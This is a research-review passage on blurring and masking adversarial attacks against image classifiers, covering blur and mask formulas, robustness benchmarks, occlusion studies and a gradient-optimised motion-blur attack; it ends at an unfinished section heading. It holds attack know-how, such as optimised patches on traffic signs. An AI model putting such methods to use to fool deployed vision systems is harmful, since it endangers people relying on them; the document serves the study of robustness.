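# Blurring and Masking Attacks on Image Classifiers, and How Far They Transfer Between Models

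## Blur, masks and the ways of attacking a classifier

Blurring and masking attacks make an image classifier, a program that assigns a label to a picture, give a wrong label by blurring the picture or covering part of it. The altered pictures are adversarial examples, inputs deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model err. Most work on adversarial examples since 2013 has dealt with faint computed noise spread over the whole picture. Blur and covering are of interest largely because they also happen by accident, as when a camera shakes or a leaf hangs in front of a road sign. In *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) said they built an attack out of motion blur because moving objects occur in front of real cameras, while noise-like patterns hardly ever do.

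### What a classifier computes

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier turns these numbers into one score, or logit, for each category. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cup", "bowl" and "vase" become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier outputs "cup". An attacker who wants any wrong answer only has to make "cup" less probable than one other category. Many of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, where the top label can have a probability well under one half.

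Most models in this literature are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, VGG-16 or Inception-v3, slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position, the filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the products, so a filter with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other gives a large value at an edge. Later layers apply filters to these results, combining edges into textures and parts over a widening area. A vision transformer, such as ViT-B/16, instead cuts the picture into square patches, 196 of them for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and repeatedly updates each list with a weighted mix of all the others. This mixing is called attention, and the network computes its weights separately for each image. Attention lets opposite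 corners of a picture affect each other from the first layer, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers to connect them.

### Blur as a weighted average

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of pixels around it. If x(q) is the original value at position q and x′(p) the new value at position p, then

x′(p) = Σ k(p, q) x(q), summed over q, with Σ k(p, q) = 1.

The weights k(p, q) make up the kernel of pixel p. They sum to one, and in ordinary blur none are negative, so the new value always lies between the darkest and brightest pixels in the average. Guo and colleagues state their attack in this general form, in which each pixel can have its own kernel. Ordinary blur uses the same kernel for every pixel, which makes it a convolution, the same sliding sum that a convolutional network performs.

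The shape of the kernel determines the kind of blur. In Gaussian blur, a pixel's weight is proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is its distance from the centre and the standard deviation σ sets the strength of the blur. The defocus kernel gives equal weight to every pixel inside a circle, because an out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light over a small disk. The usual way to imitate motion blur is to shift the image along a path in N small steps and average the N copies, as though the camera had moved during the exposure.

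Consider a row of six grey pixels, three dark (0.1) followed by three bright (0.9), that continues in the same shades at both ends. A three-pixel Gaussian kernel with weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 (σ is about 0.85 pixels) turns the third pixel into 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, and the fourth into 0.70. This shrinks the step at the edge from 0.8 to 0.4 and leaves the flat stretches unchanged. A motion kernel with three weights of one third would instead shrink the step to about 0.27.

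### Masks and what fills them

Masking follows a different formula:

x′ = (1 − m) x + m r.

Here m is the mask, with a value for each pixel, and r is the filling. The original pixel stays where m is 0, the filling replaces it where m is 1, and values in between blend the two. The filling may be a constant colour, a blurred copy of the same picture, or a coloured pattern. *NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of defences, uses a square patch whose pattern the attacker optimises. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) uses thin rotated rectangles that look like scratches.

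Covering the fourth and fifth pixels of the example row gives the last two lines of this table.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Motion blur | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mask, grey filling (0.5) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Mask, blurred filling | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

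The grey filling hides part of the bright area and creates a new edge between the fifth and sixth pixels, where the original was flat. Blurred filling mostly removes detail. This difference matters when a computer searches for the most damaging mask. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, optimised masks to find which part of a picture a classifier relies on. They noticed that constant colours and noise, which create sharp contrasts, produced misleading artefacts more easily than blur did.

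For constant and noise fillings, Fong and Vedaldi let m = 1 keep a pixel, the reverse of the formula above. In their blur version, the mask sets the width of the blur kernel at each pixel instead of blending a sharp picture with a blurred one. The results differ at intermediate mask values, where a half-and-half blend leaves sharp edges visible at half strength but a narrower kernel softens them. Blurring a chosen region by either method counts as both a blur attack and a masking attack.

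### Why the usual limit on noise fits blur badly

An additive-noise attack computes a pattern δ the same size as the original image x and adds it to produce x′ = x + δ. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. It calculates how the model's error changes with each pixel value, then moves every value by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, and MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step keeps part of the previous direction.

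These attacks keep the pattern faint by limiting its Lp norm, ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) describes the three common versions: L0 counts the pixels that differ, L2 is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical bound in its benchmark, an L∞ norm of at most 16/255, or about 0.063.

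We can also compute the norm of δ = x′ − x for a blurred image, but the norm is a poor measure of how blurred the image is. In the example row, the Gaussian kernel changed two pixels by 0.2, more than three times what the benchmark's bound allows. If the row had stepped from 0.45 to 0.55, the same kernel would have changed no pixel by more than 0.025, which is well within the bound. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) bases a measure of smoothness on the fact that a smooth image changes less under smoothing than a detailed one.

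The choice of norm can reverse the ranking. If the row is lengthened to 100 pixels with a single edge, the L2 norm of the blur stays at 0.28, while noise of 16/255 on every pixel has an L2 norm of 0.63. The blur is then smaller than the noise by L2, although it is larger by L∞. This probably explains two seemingly contradictory remarks. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) cites blurring as a well-known case of a large visible change with a small L2 norm, while Nan and colleagues argue that a bound loose enough to admit blur, occlusion or distortion may also admit pictures of quite different classes.

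Changes other than blur can also produce large distances between images that look alike to people. Sharif and colleagues report that people still recognise small images at once after a slight rotation or shift that changes at least 3,010 of their 3,072 values. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the large distances arise mostly along the outlines of objects, because a shift lines up bright pixels with dark ones there. A change with a small norm can also mislead people. When Sharif and colleagues altered about 4% of the pixels in pictures of handwritten digits, choosing the changes to mislead people, viewers gave the correct digit only about 3% of the time.

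### Other limits, and the person who must still name the object

Studies of blur and masks mostly limit what the attacker controls directly. For blur, they limit the size of the kernel and sometimes its weights. Nan and colleagues start from a uniform 5-by-5 kernel, in which every weight is 0.04, and let the attacker change each weight by at most 0.025. Every picture in that test is therefore blurred before the attack, which only adjusts the blur.

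The corresponding quantity for masks is coverage, the fraction of the image's pixels that the mask changes. Two per cent of a 224-by-224 image is about 1,000 pixels. Reported figures are not always strict limits. Gupta and colleagues apply their 2% threshold to the average coverage over a whole batch of images. Once the average reaches 2%, the search stops adding strokes and starts replacing existing ones. Single images can exceed 2%, so Gupta and colleagues call the setting "nominal".

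A third option is to score how natural the result looks. Guo and colleagues use BRISQUE, which rates an image from the statistics of natural scenes, without comparing it with the original; lower values mean a more natural picture. They reject Lp norms and two standard similarity measures, PSNR and SSIM, because a moved or blurred object no longer lines up with the original pixel by pixel. *A survey on facial image deblurring* (2023) describes another score of this type, NIQE, and contrasts it with LPIPS, which compares an image with the original by measuring the distance between their internal features in a trained network. A photograph can look like an ordinary blurred photograph even when its content is unrecognizable, and these naturalness scores don't detect that.

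Any classifier will fail on a picture blurred to an even grey, so an attack shows a fault only if a person can still name the object. Nan and colleagues include this condition in their definition, which allows only changes that leave the meaning of the image intact. The direct way to check is to ask people, as Sharif and colleagues did for their norm experiments. They recruited 399 participants and had separate groups label the original and altered pictures, so that nobody labelling an altered image had seen the original. Capping kernel size or coverage is much easier, but it is only an indirect check. For example, the 7-by-7 patch that Nan and colleagues place in the middle of a 32-by-32 traffic sign covers less than 5% of the image, but it may well hide the digit that distinguishes one speed limit from another.

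### What the attacker has access to

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can compute its gradients, which measure how its error responds to each pixel or each kernel weight. In a query attack, the attacker submits images, looks at the output and tries again. Wang and colleagues distinguish query attacks in which the model returns scores from those in which it returns only its final label. Scores help a great deal because the attacker can see whether a failed trial at least lowered the model's confidence. Gupta and colleagues rely on scores and allow 5,000 or 10,000 rounds of trials per attack.

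In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the image without access to the model under attack, called the target model. The attacker uses gradients or queries to make the image against a different model, the source model, and then tries the same image on the target. Wang and colleagues call the source model the "surrogate" and the target model the "victim". The term "targeted attack" is unrelated to "target model". It means an attack that aims for one particular wrong label, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

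The least demanding attacks can be carried out without using a model. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tests simple transformations on commercial image-moderation services without tuning them to any particular service. Blur at a preset strength also needs no model. It is the natural baseline for blur attacks because optimising a blur is only worth the effort if it causes more errors than a fixed one.

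### Counting successes

The success rate of an attack is the share of attacked images that a model gets wrong, but studies of transfer calculate it differently. Suppose that an attack on 100 images fools the source model on 80. The target model mislabels 40 of the 100, and 28 of these are among the 80. Wang and colleagues divide by all attacked images, which gives a success rate of 40% on the target. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define a "fooling rate" that considers only images that fooled the source, which gives 28 out of 80, or 35%. Gupta and colleagues count an image only if the target's answer changes between the clean and altered versions, which leaves out images that the target already mislabelled in the same way.

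Retention measures how much of an attack's success carries over to another model. It is the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the source, which in this example is 40/80, or 50%. Retention can make a weak attack look better than a strong one. An attack that falls from 30% to 24% retains 80% of its success, while one that falls from 98% to 49% retains only 50%, yet the second fools about twice as many images on the target. Retention and the success rate on the target are therefore not much use separately.

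### A shared weakness and a transferable example

An attack can succeed on many models without producing images that transfer well between them, as Gupta and colleagues found with their scratch-like masks. They tested the masks on seven ImageNet classifiers, four convolutional networks and three transformers, and ran a new search for each. At the nominal 2% setting, with up to 10,000 rounds, the success rate was between 95% and 100% on every model. They describe this as a shared vulnerability, which seems fair given these results. When they tried the finished images from one model on another, though, they found only moderate transfer between related convolutional networks, and less between convolutional networks and transformers.

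Models share a weakness if the same kind of attack succeeds on each of them when the attacker reruns it there. An altered image is transferable if that same image fools several models. If an image transfers between two models, both are vulnerable to that kind of alteration, at least on that picture. A shared weakness doesn't imply that images transfer, because the placement of strokes that fools one model may differ from the placement that fools another. A shared weakness is enough for an attacker who can query each system thousands of times, but one who gets a single attempt at an unfamiliar system needs an image that transfers.

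## How much ordinary blur and occlusion cost a classifier

Fixed blur is the baseline for a blur attack, and a randomly placed mask is the baseline for a mask of the same size that an attacker positions. Experiments without an attacker provide these baselines, and their error rates are high.

### Fixed blur on ImageNet

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, ran one of the first large tests. They took 10,000 ImageNet pictures, ten from each category, and blurred them with Gaussian kernels whose σ ranged from 1 to 9 pixels. They tested a version of AlexNet, VGG-CNN-S, VGG-16 and GoogleNet on the blurred pictures, and all four convolutional networks lost a lot of accuracy even at moderate blur. At σ = 2, a photograph of a Persian cat was labelled "toy poodle". Reduced contrast and all but the heaviest JPEG compression had little effect on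 their accuracy.

Dodge and Karam also compared the outputs of VGG-16's filters on sharp and blurred versions of the cat picture. The differences were slight in the first layer but grew large by the last convolutional layer. They suspect that blur removes textures the network relies on. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, and the layer comparison uses a single picture.

Their blur results are curves on a graph. For numbers, the usual reference is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It consists of the ImageNet validation pictures with 15 kinds of corruption applied, each at five strengths. Four of the 15 are blurs: defocus blur, motion blur, glass blur (which imitates a frosted window) and zoom blur (which imitates a camera moving rapidly towards the object). The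 rules discourage training on these corruptions, so the benchmark measures how well a network classifies pictures with kinds of damage it wasn't trained on.

Hendrycks and Dietterich report each result relative to AlexNet. If E₁ to E₅ are a network's error rates at the five strengths of one corruption, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's, then

corruption error = (E₁ + … + E₅) / (A₁ + … + A₅).

ResNet-50's corruption error of 75% for defocus blur means that its error rate is 75% of AlexNet's. AlexNet mislabels 82.0% of the defocus-blurred pictures on average, so ResNet-50 mislabels 0.75 × 82.0, or about 61.5%. The same conversion gives the blur rows of this table, which shows the percentage of pictures mislabelled, averaged over the five strengths.

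| | AlexNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp pictures | 44 | 28 | 30 | 24 |
| Defocus blur | 82 | 73 | 69 | 62 |
| Glass blur | 83 | 81 | 75 | 74 |
| Motion blur | 79 | 71 | 68 | 61 |
| Zoom blur | 80 | 72 | 71 | 64 |

The newer networks make fewer errors on blurred pictures, but they also make fewer on sharp ones. Defocus blur adds about 38 percentage points to the error rate of both AlexNet and ResNet-50. Glass blur adds about 50 points for ResNet-50 but only 39 for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern across all 15 corruptions and concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. Some larger networks did better. ResNeXt-101's loss of accuracy averaged 80% of AlexNet's, compared with 105% for ResNet-50.

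These figures set a high baseline for blur attacks. ResNet-50 labels 76.1% of sharp pictures correctly but only about 38.5% of defocused ones, so defocus must make at least 49% of its correct answers wrong. For glass blur, the minimum is 65%. These averages over five strengths include very strong blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their corruptions as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing", so some of the errors are probably on pictures that people couldn't name either. A fair baseline for an attack is a fixed blur of the same strength rather than the average.

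A second benchmark by the same researchers, ImageNet-P, measures how often a small change to an image changes the classifier's label, whether or not that label was correct. It turns each image into a sequence of more than 30 frames, each slightly different from the one before. In the motion-blur sequences, ResNet-50's label changes between neighbouring frames about 6% of the time. A slight adjustment to a blur can therefore change the label, which suggests that an attacker could benefit from choosing the blur deliberately.

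### Blur in transformers and large pretrained models

Vision transformers do better on ImageNet-C, though their training probably accounts for much of the difference. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size. The mean corruption error, averaged over all 15 corruptions and not just blur, was 76.7% for ResNet-50 and 54.6% for DeiT-S. But the usual training of DeiT-S includes many artificially altered pictures. When ResNet-50 was also trained on altered pictures, using a method called AugMix, its error fell to 65.3%, about halfway to that of DeiT-S. The paper also tested models trained without such alterations but on "stylised" pictures, which keep an object's shape and replace its texture. With that training, the transformer had the higher error, at 84.0% against 77.3% for ResNet-50.

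More recent results come largely from medical imaging. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) compares convolutional networks, transformers and large pretrained models on small pictures of cells. It reports that accuracy stays nearly constant up to σ = 0.4 and falls rapidly from σ = 0.8. Transformers are the most accurate with and without blur, but the large pretrained models lose accuracy at much the same rate as compact convolutional networks. These σ values don't carry over to photographs, where an object may be a hundred pixels wide and σ = 0.8 is a faint blur. But as with AlexNet and ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, better accuracy on sharp pictures didn't bring a smaller loss from blur.

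Other studies of large pretrained models measure embeddings instead of errors. An embedding is the list of numbers that such a model computes from a picture, which a small classifier can use to choose a label. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) tests whether motion blur in one square of a chest X-ray leaves a detectable trace in the embedding. With a square 16 pixels wide, detection was no better than guessing for any of five transformers. With a 64-pixel square, the two best models scored between 0.69 and 0.77 on vertical blur, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector that used the features of the affected patches scored about 1 on the same blur. The patch features therefore contain the information, but much of it is lost when the model condenses the whole picture into one embedding.

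This suggests that a small blurred square will rarely change a label computed from the embedding unless someone chooses the square and the blur to change it, though the X-ray study didn't measure labels. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) uses cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of numbers, to compare the embeddings of original and altered pictures, including ones with defocus and glass blur. It tests CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on pictures without labels. We can't convert these similarities into error rates, because a large shift in the embedding may not change the label, while a small one may cross the boundary between two categories.

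### Sliding a grey square across the picture

In the best-known occlusion experiment, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether their classifier relied on the object itself or on its surroundings. They covered part of a picture with a grey square, recorded the probability of the correct label, and repeated this with the square in different positions across the whole picture. On a map of these probabilities, low values mark the parts of the picture that matter most to the classification.

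One of Zeiler and Fergus's pictures shows a pomeranian with a ball. The network still labelled it "pomeranian" with the grey square almost anywhere in the picture. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of the right label dropped sharply and the top label became "tennis ball", a reasonable description of what was still visible. They concluded that the network locates objects, although they showed only three such examples. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) reports that later researchers replaced the grey with random pixel values.

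### Removing patches at random or by importance

Naseer and colleagues divided each picture into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, the same patches that many vision transformers use, and turned some of them black. With half the squares removed at random, DeiT-S still labelled 70% of the ImageNet validation pictures correctly. ResNet-50's accuracy was 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 categories. DeiT-B, a larger version of DeiT-S, reached 37% with 90% of the squares removed.

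They also removed squares by importance, using the attention of another transformer, DINO, to separate the main object from the background. Half of the "foreground information" measured this way may occupy only a tenth of the pixels. DeiT-B's accuracy fell from 81.7% on whole pictures to 75.5% with half of all squares removed at random, and to roughly 70% with half of either the foreground or the background removed. Transformers kept their advantage over ResNet-50 in the importance tests too.

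Masks that line up with a transformer's patches might favour it, so Naseer and colleagues shifted the grid, changed the size of the squares and removed single pixels. The transformers mostly kept their advantage, although one large transformer, ViT-L, lost considerable accuracy when the mask grid didn't match its patches. With a grid of 16 large squares, the accuracy gap between the transformers and ResNet-50 was much smaller, probably because large holes can remove the object entirely.

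It is still odd that ResNet-50 did no better than guessing, because half a photograph usually shows enough to recognise the object. Another of their tests suggests why. They shrank each picture to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224-by-224 frame. Shrinking loses some detail, but DeiT-S still labelled 62.9% of these pictures correctly, while ResNet-50 labelled only 5.4% correctly. Large black areas apparently disturb ResNet-50 even when they hide no part of the picture.

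Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that as they blacked out more patches of an image, ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few categories such as crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle, maze and carton. These labels describe the black squares better than what is left of the photograph. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the changed predictions had little to do with the original subject. Filling the patches with other colours or random pixels made little difference. Blurring them reduced the problem but left some of the content visible.

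Part of the gap seems to come from architecture. Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-S with the same alterations, cropping and mirroring, and ViT-S still kept its answers much longer as patches were hidden. This held even when they blacked out the patches, although removing them from ViT-S's input worked better. Training also matters. ResNet-50 became much steadier after training on pictures with half of their patches blacked out. In *MixPro* (2023), a different way of mixing training pictures raised DeiT-S's accuracy at every level of patch removal. The 0.1% is therefore a poor measure of how much a convolutional network depends on the hidden half of a picture.

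### Real objects in the way

Black squares on a grid are also unlike most of what blocks a camera's view. For *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024), Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues collected about 88,000 pictures cut from video, in which real things partly hide animals, people and other objects from 23 categories. They trained each network on unobstructed pictures, then tested it separately on pictures with none, up to half, and more than half of the object hidden. They also pasted artificial coverings, such as black boxes, onto clear pictures. The table gives the percentage labelled correctly.

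| | Nothing hidden | More than half hidden, real objects | More than half hidden, black boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 46.8 | 54.0 |
| ViT-B | 80.0 | 47.7 | 25.8 |
| DeiT-B | 86.2 | 57.4 | 74.8 |
| Swin-B | 89.1 | 59.4 | 78.5 |

Every network in the table loses between 29 and 33 points when real objects are in the way. The best transformers remain ahead, but they were already ahead on clear pictures, and Kassaw and colleagues conclude that none of the models has an advantage specific to occlusion. This substantially qualifies the patch-removal results. The results are very different with black boxes, where DeiT-B holds up well but ViT-B does far worse than ResNet-50. ViT-B and DeiT-B have essentially the same structure and differ mainly in their training, so knowing that a model is a transformer is not enough to predict how it will respond to a mask.

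Kassaw and colleagues regard artificial coverings as a reasonable substitute for real ones when ranking models, because the rankings agree closely overall. ViT-B is a clear exception, ranking eighth of 14 models when real objects hide up to half of the subject but last with every kind of artificial covering.

Part of the loss is unavoidable, because occlusion can hide the features that distinguish one category from another. To estimate how much, Kassaw and colleagues asked 20 people to label 200 pictures each and left out the two least accurate. The others scored 94.7% on clear pictures and 80.0% when more than half of the object was hidden. The best network, a version of Swin-B, fell from 94.0% to 77.2% on the same set, losing about two percentage points more than people did.

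The gap was wider for scattered coverings such as grids and thin lines. At the highest coverage, Swin-B fell about nine points further behind people on these than on solid boxes. Pieces four pixels wide or smaller widened the gap most. Kassaw and colleagues suggest that small pieces contaminate many patches, while a large one fills whole patches that the network can ignore. This may be one reason thin strokes work well as attack masks.

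*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) found the same pattern in versions of CLIP on 18 classes of vehicle. Its scores are higher when accuracy falls more slowly as coverage grows. The smallest model in one family scored 44% under simulated rain and 47% under snow, and between 59% and 69% under three patterns of larger blocks. The largest model in that family scored 69% for rain, 71% for snow, and 79% to 84% for the blocks. The study ran each evaluation only once, so small differences between models mean little.

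### Whether models fail on the same pictures

Two models with the same error rate may fail on the same pictures or on quite different ones. Error consistency measures this after allowing for chance:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e).

Here o is the share of pictures on which both models are right or both are wrong, and e is the share we would expect if their errors were unrelated. If two models are each right on 60% of pictures, e is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. κ is then 0 if they agree on 52% of pictures, and 1 if they fail on exactly the same pictures.

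*Beyond accuracy* (2020) applies this measure to people and to 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The networks' errors were more consistent with one another than the people's were. The comparisons include silhouettes and ordinary ImageNet photographs, so they are only indirect evidence about blur and masks.

Two classifiers that each mislabel most blurred pictures must fail on some of the same ones. ResNet-50 mislabels about 61.5% of the defocused pictures in ImageNet-C and VGG-19 about 73%. These rates add up to 134.5%, so at least about 34.5% of the pictures must fool both networks. Even if their errors were independent, VGG-19 would mislabel about 73% of the pictures that fool ResNet-50. A high transfer rate may therefore show only that the blur was strong, unless the study also reports how often the target model fails under a fixed blur of the same strength.

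Models can also fail very differently when patches are removed. With half of the squares black, ResNet-50 mislabels almost every picture, while DeiT-S labels 70% correctly. DeiT-S is therefore right on about 70% of the pictures that ResNet-50 gets wrong. The kinds of mistakes can differ too. In an example from Jain and colleagues, ResNet-50 labeled a masked picture of a flatworm "jigsaw puzzle", while ViT-S, at its worst, labeled it "sea slug".

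### Average damage and the worst case

All these experiments measure average damage, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case on each picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich make the same distinction, defining corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often they occur, and adversarial robustness as its accuracy under the most harmful small change.

The average success rate of a set of blur kernels can be far below the success rate of an attacker who chooses the best kernel for each picture. Suppose we try ten kernels of equal strength on 100 pictures, and each kernel fools the classifier on 20 of them. The average success rate is 20%. The attacker's success rate is also 20% if all ten kernels fool the classifier on the same 20 pictures, but it could be as high as 100% if they fool it on different pictures.

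The grey square shows the same difference on a single picture. Averaged over all its positions, it hardly affects how the pomeranian is classified, but an attacker would put it over the dog's face. A square 32 pixels wide covers 2% of a 224-by-224 picture, and moving it in steps of eight pixels to find that position takes only 625 trials.

Removing patches by importance is closer to an attack, but the patches are selected using DINO rather than the classifier under test, so they may not be the ones whose removal would hurt that classifier most. Zeiler and Fergus found a similar mismatch within a single network. In their picture of a car, the strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the side, but covering the wheel hurt the classification more than covering the lettering.

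## Blur chosen by gradient to fool a model

An attacker with access to a model can adjust a blur's settings separately for each picture. Blurring consists only of multiplications and additions, so the attacker can use the model's gradient to calculate how each blur weight affects the model's error. The new value of pixel p is the sum of k(p, q) x(q) over pixels q, where x(q) is the original value of pixel q and k(p, q) is its weight. If the error rises with the new value of p at the rate g(p), it rises with k(p, q) at the rate g(p) x(q). The attacker shifts weight towards the positions with the highest rates, blurs the picture again and repeats.

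### A separate kernel for every pixel

The least restricted attack that Guo and colleagues describe gives every pixel its own kernel, in which the pixel's own weight must be the largest. Each kernel can have only a limited number of non-zero weights, up to 15 in the main experiments. A limit of one leaves the picture unchanged, and higher limits allow stronger changes.

Formally this is a blur, but the results look like noise. The reason is easier to see if we rewrite the weighted average as a change to the pixel:

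x′(p) − x(p) = Σ k(p, q) (x(q) − x(p)), summed over q.

In a striped fabric whose pixels alternate between 0.4 and 0.6, a three-pixel kernel can leave a dark pixel unchanged by keeping all the weight on it, or raise it to as much as 0.53 by weighting all three pixels equally. A bright pixel can fall as far as 0.47. The attacker chooses each pixel's value within its range independently, so one dark stripe may brighten while the next stays the same. This free version, with a separate kernel for each pixel, is therefore close to an additive-noise attack whose limit depends on local contrast. The limit is 0.13 on the fabric, about twice the common bound of 16/255, and zero in a patch of even sky.

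### From free kernels to motion blur

Guo and colleagues make the pixels move together to produce something that looks like motion blur. They call this version ABBA, for motion-based adversarial blur attack. It uses a saliency map from PoolNet, a network that finds the most conspicuous object in a picture, to separate that object from the background. It then gives each region its own movement, consisting of a horizontal and a vertical shift of at most 0.4 times the size of the picture.

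ABBA divides each movement into N equal sub-steps and makes a shifted copy of the region at each one. An object that moves 30 pixels in 15 sub-steps produces copies two pixels apart. The blurred picture is a weighted average of the copies, with one set of weights for the whole object and another for the whole background.

The search starts from the sharp picture, with no movement and all the weight on the original pixel. In each round, ABBA passes the gradient of the model's error back through the blurred picture to the weights and the two movements, then updates them all. It stops after ten rounds, or earlier if the model gives a wrong label. ABBA shifts the copies with a spatial transformer, a network component that can move a picture by a fraction of a pixel by interpolating between neighbouring values. Shifts by whole pixels would block the gradient, because a tiny change in the movement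 would leave the picture unchanged.

Equal weights would imitate an object moving at constant speed during the exposure, while unequal weights imitate one that spends longer at some points on its path. Because ABBA must give the original position the largest weight, the object spends the most time there, which should leave a fairly distinct image with fainter copies trailing from it.

*Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) attacks programs that follow several objects through a video. It also averages shifted copies so that gradients can reach the blur settings, but the attacker has less choice because the blur imitates a camera sensor that vibrates about 866 times during one exposure. A vibrating sensor spends most of its time near the two ends of its swing, and this motion determines the weights of the copies. Ten copies are enough to approximate the resulting blur.

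ABBA has far fewer adjustable settings than the free version. Its two kernels of 15 weights each and two movements give 32 free numbers, while the input of Inception-v3 has 268,203 values. The gradient for a shared weight is also a sum over every pixel in the region. When different pixels call for opposite changes to that weight, their contributions partly cancel, whereas separate kernels allow a different change at each pixel.

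### How often ABBA fools its source model

Guo and colleagues tested the attack on the ImageNet-like images from the NeurIPS 2017 adversarial-example competition. They attacked four convolutional networks, using each network's own gradients. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 34.7 | 26.7 | 20.1 | 32.5 |
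| Defocus blur | 30.0 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 36.8 |
| ABBA, object only | 21.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| ABBA, background only | 30.9 | 31.7 | 25.8 | 33.3 |
| ABBA, whole picture moving as one | 62.4 | 66.7 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| ABBA | 65.6 | 74.9 | 71.6 | 73.1 |
| Free kernel for each pixel | 89.2 | 88.1 | 92.0 | 86.2 |

On Inception-v3, ABBA succeeds nearly twice as often as Gaussian blur, and the free version comes within nine percentage points of MI-FGSM, which uses noise and reaches 97.8%. Moving the object and the background separately adds only three to eight points over moving the whole picture. Blurring just one of the two regions fools each network on at most about a third of the pictures.

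Most of ABBA's advantage comes from the weights. Guo and colleagues also tested a version that optimises the two movements but keeps all the weights equal, as in ordinary motion blur. It fooled Inception-v3 on 36.4% of the pictures, hardly better than the Gaussian baseline, while ABBA fooled it on 65.3% in the same test. Diagonal movement was the most damaging, which Guo and colleagues attribute mostly to their limit applying to each axis separately. A shift of 0.4 along both axes makes a path of about 0.57.

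The success rate also depends on how much blur the limits permit. With the widest settings tested, ABBA fooled Inception-v3 on 94.8% of the pictures, but the blur became more obvious as the limits widened. The settings used for the table were chosen as a compromise between success and appearance.

The strength of the blur in the Gaussian baseline probably depends on the source model. Inception-v3 mislabels 34.7% of the Gaussian-blurred pictures when it is the source itself, but only 14.2% when Inception-v4 is. A fixed blur would produce the same pictures for either source, so the two error rates would be equal. Most likely, the software increased the blur on each picture until the source model failed or the blur reached a limit. In that case, 34.7% is the share of pictures on which some Gaussian blur within the limit succeeds, and a fixed blur within that limit would do no better.

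The limit is also unclear. Guo and colleagues give the standard deviation as 15, but a Gaussian that wide would make most objects unrecognisable, and Dodge and Karam found large losses in accuracy at much smaller values. A success rate of 34.7% fits a kernel 15 pixels across much better. ABBA's lead seems real, but we can't be sure that ABBA was compared with an equally strong blur.

Mistakes on the sharp pictures are a smaller worry here. One of the weaker blurs, made against Inception-v4, fooled Inception-v3 on only 2.7% of the pictures. Inception-v3's existing mistakes therefore can't add much more than 2.7 percentage points to its figures in the table, unless that blur corrected many of them.

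### Learning the width of a Gaussian kernel

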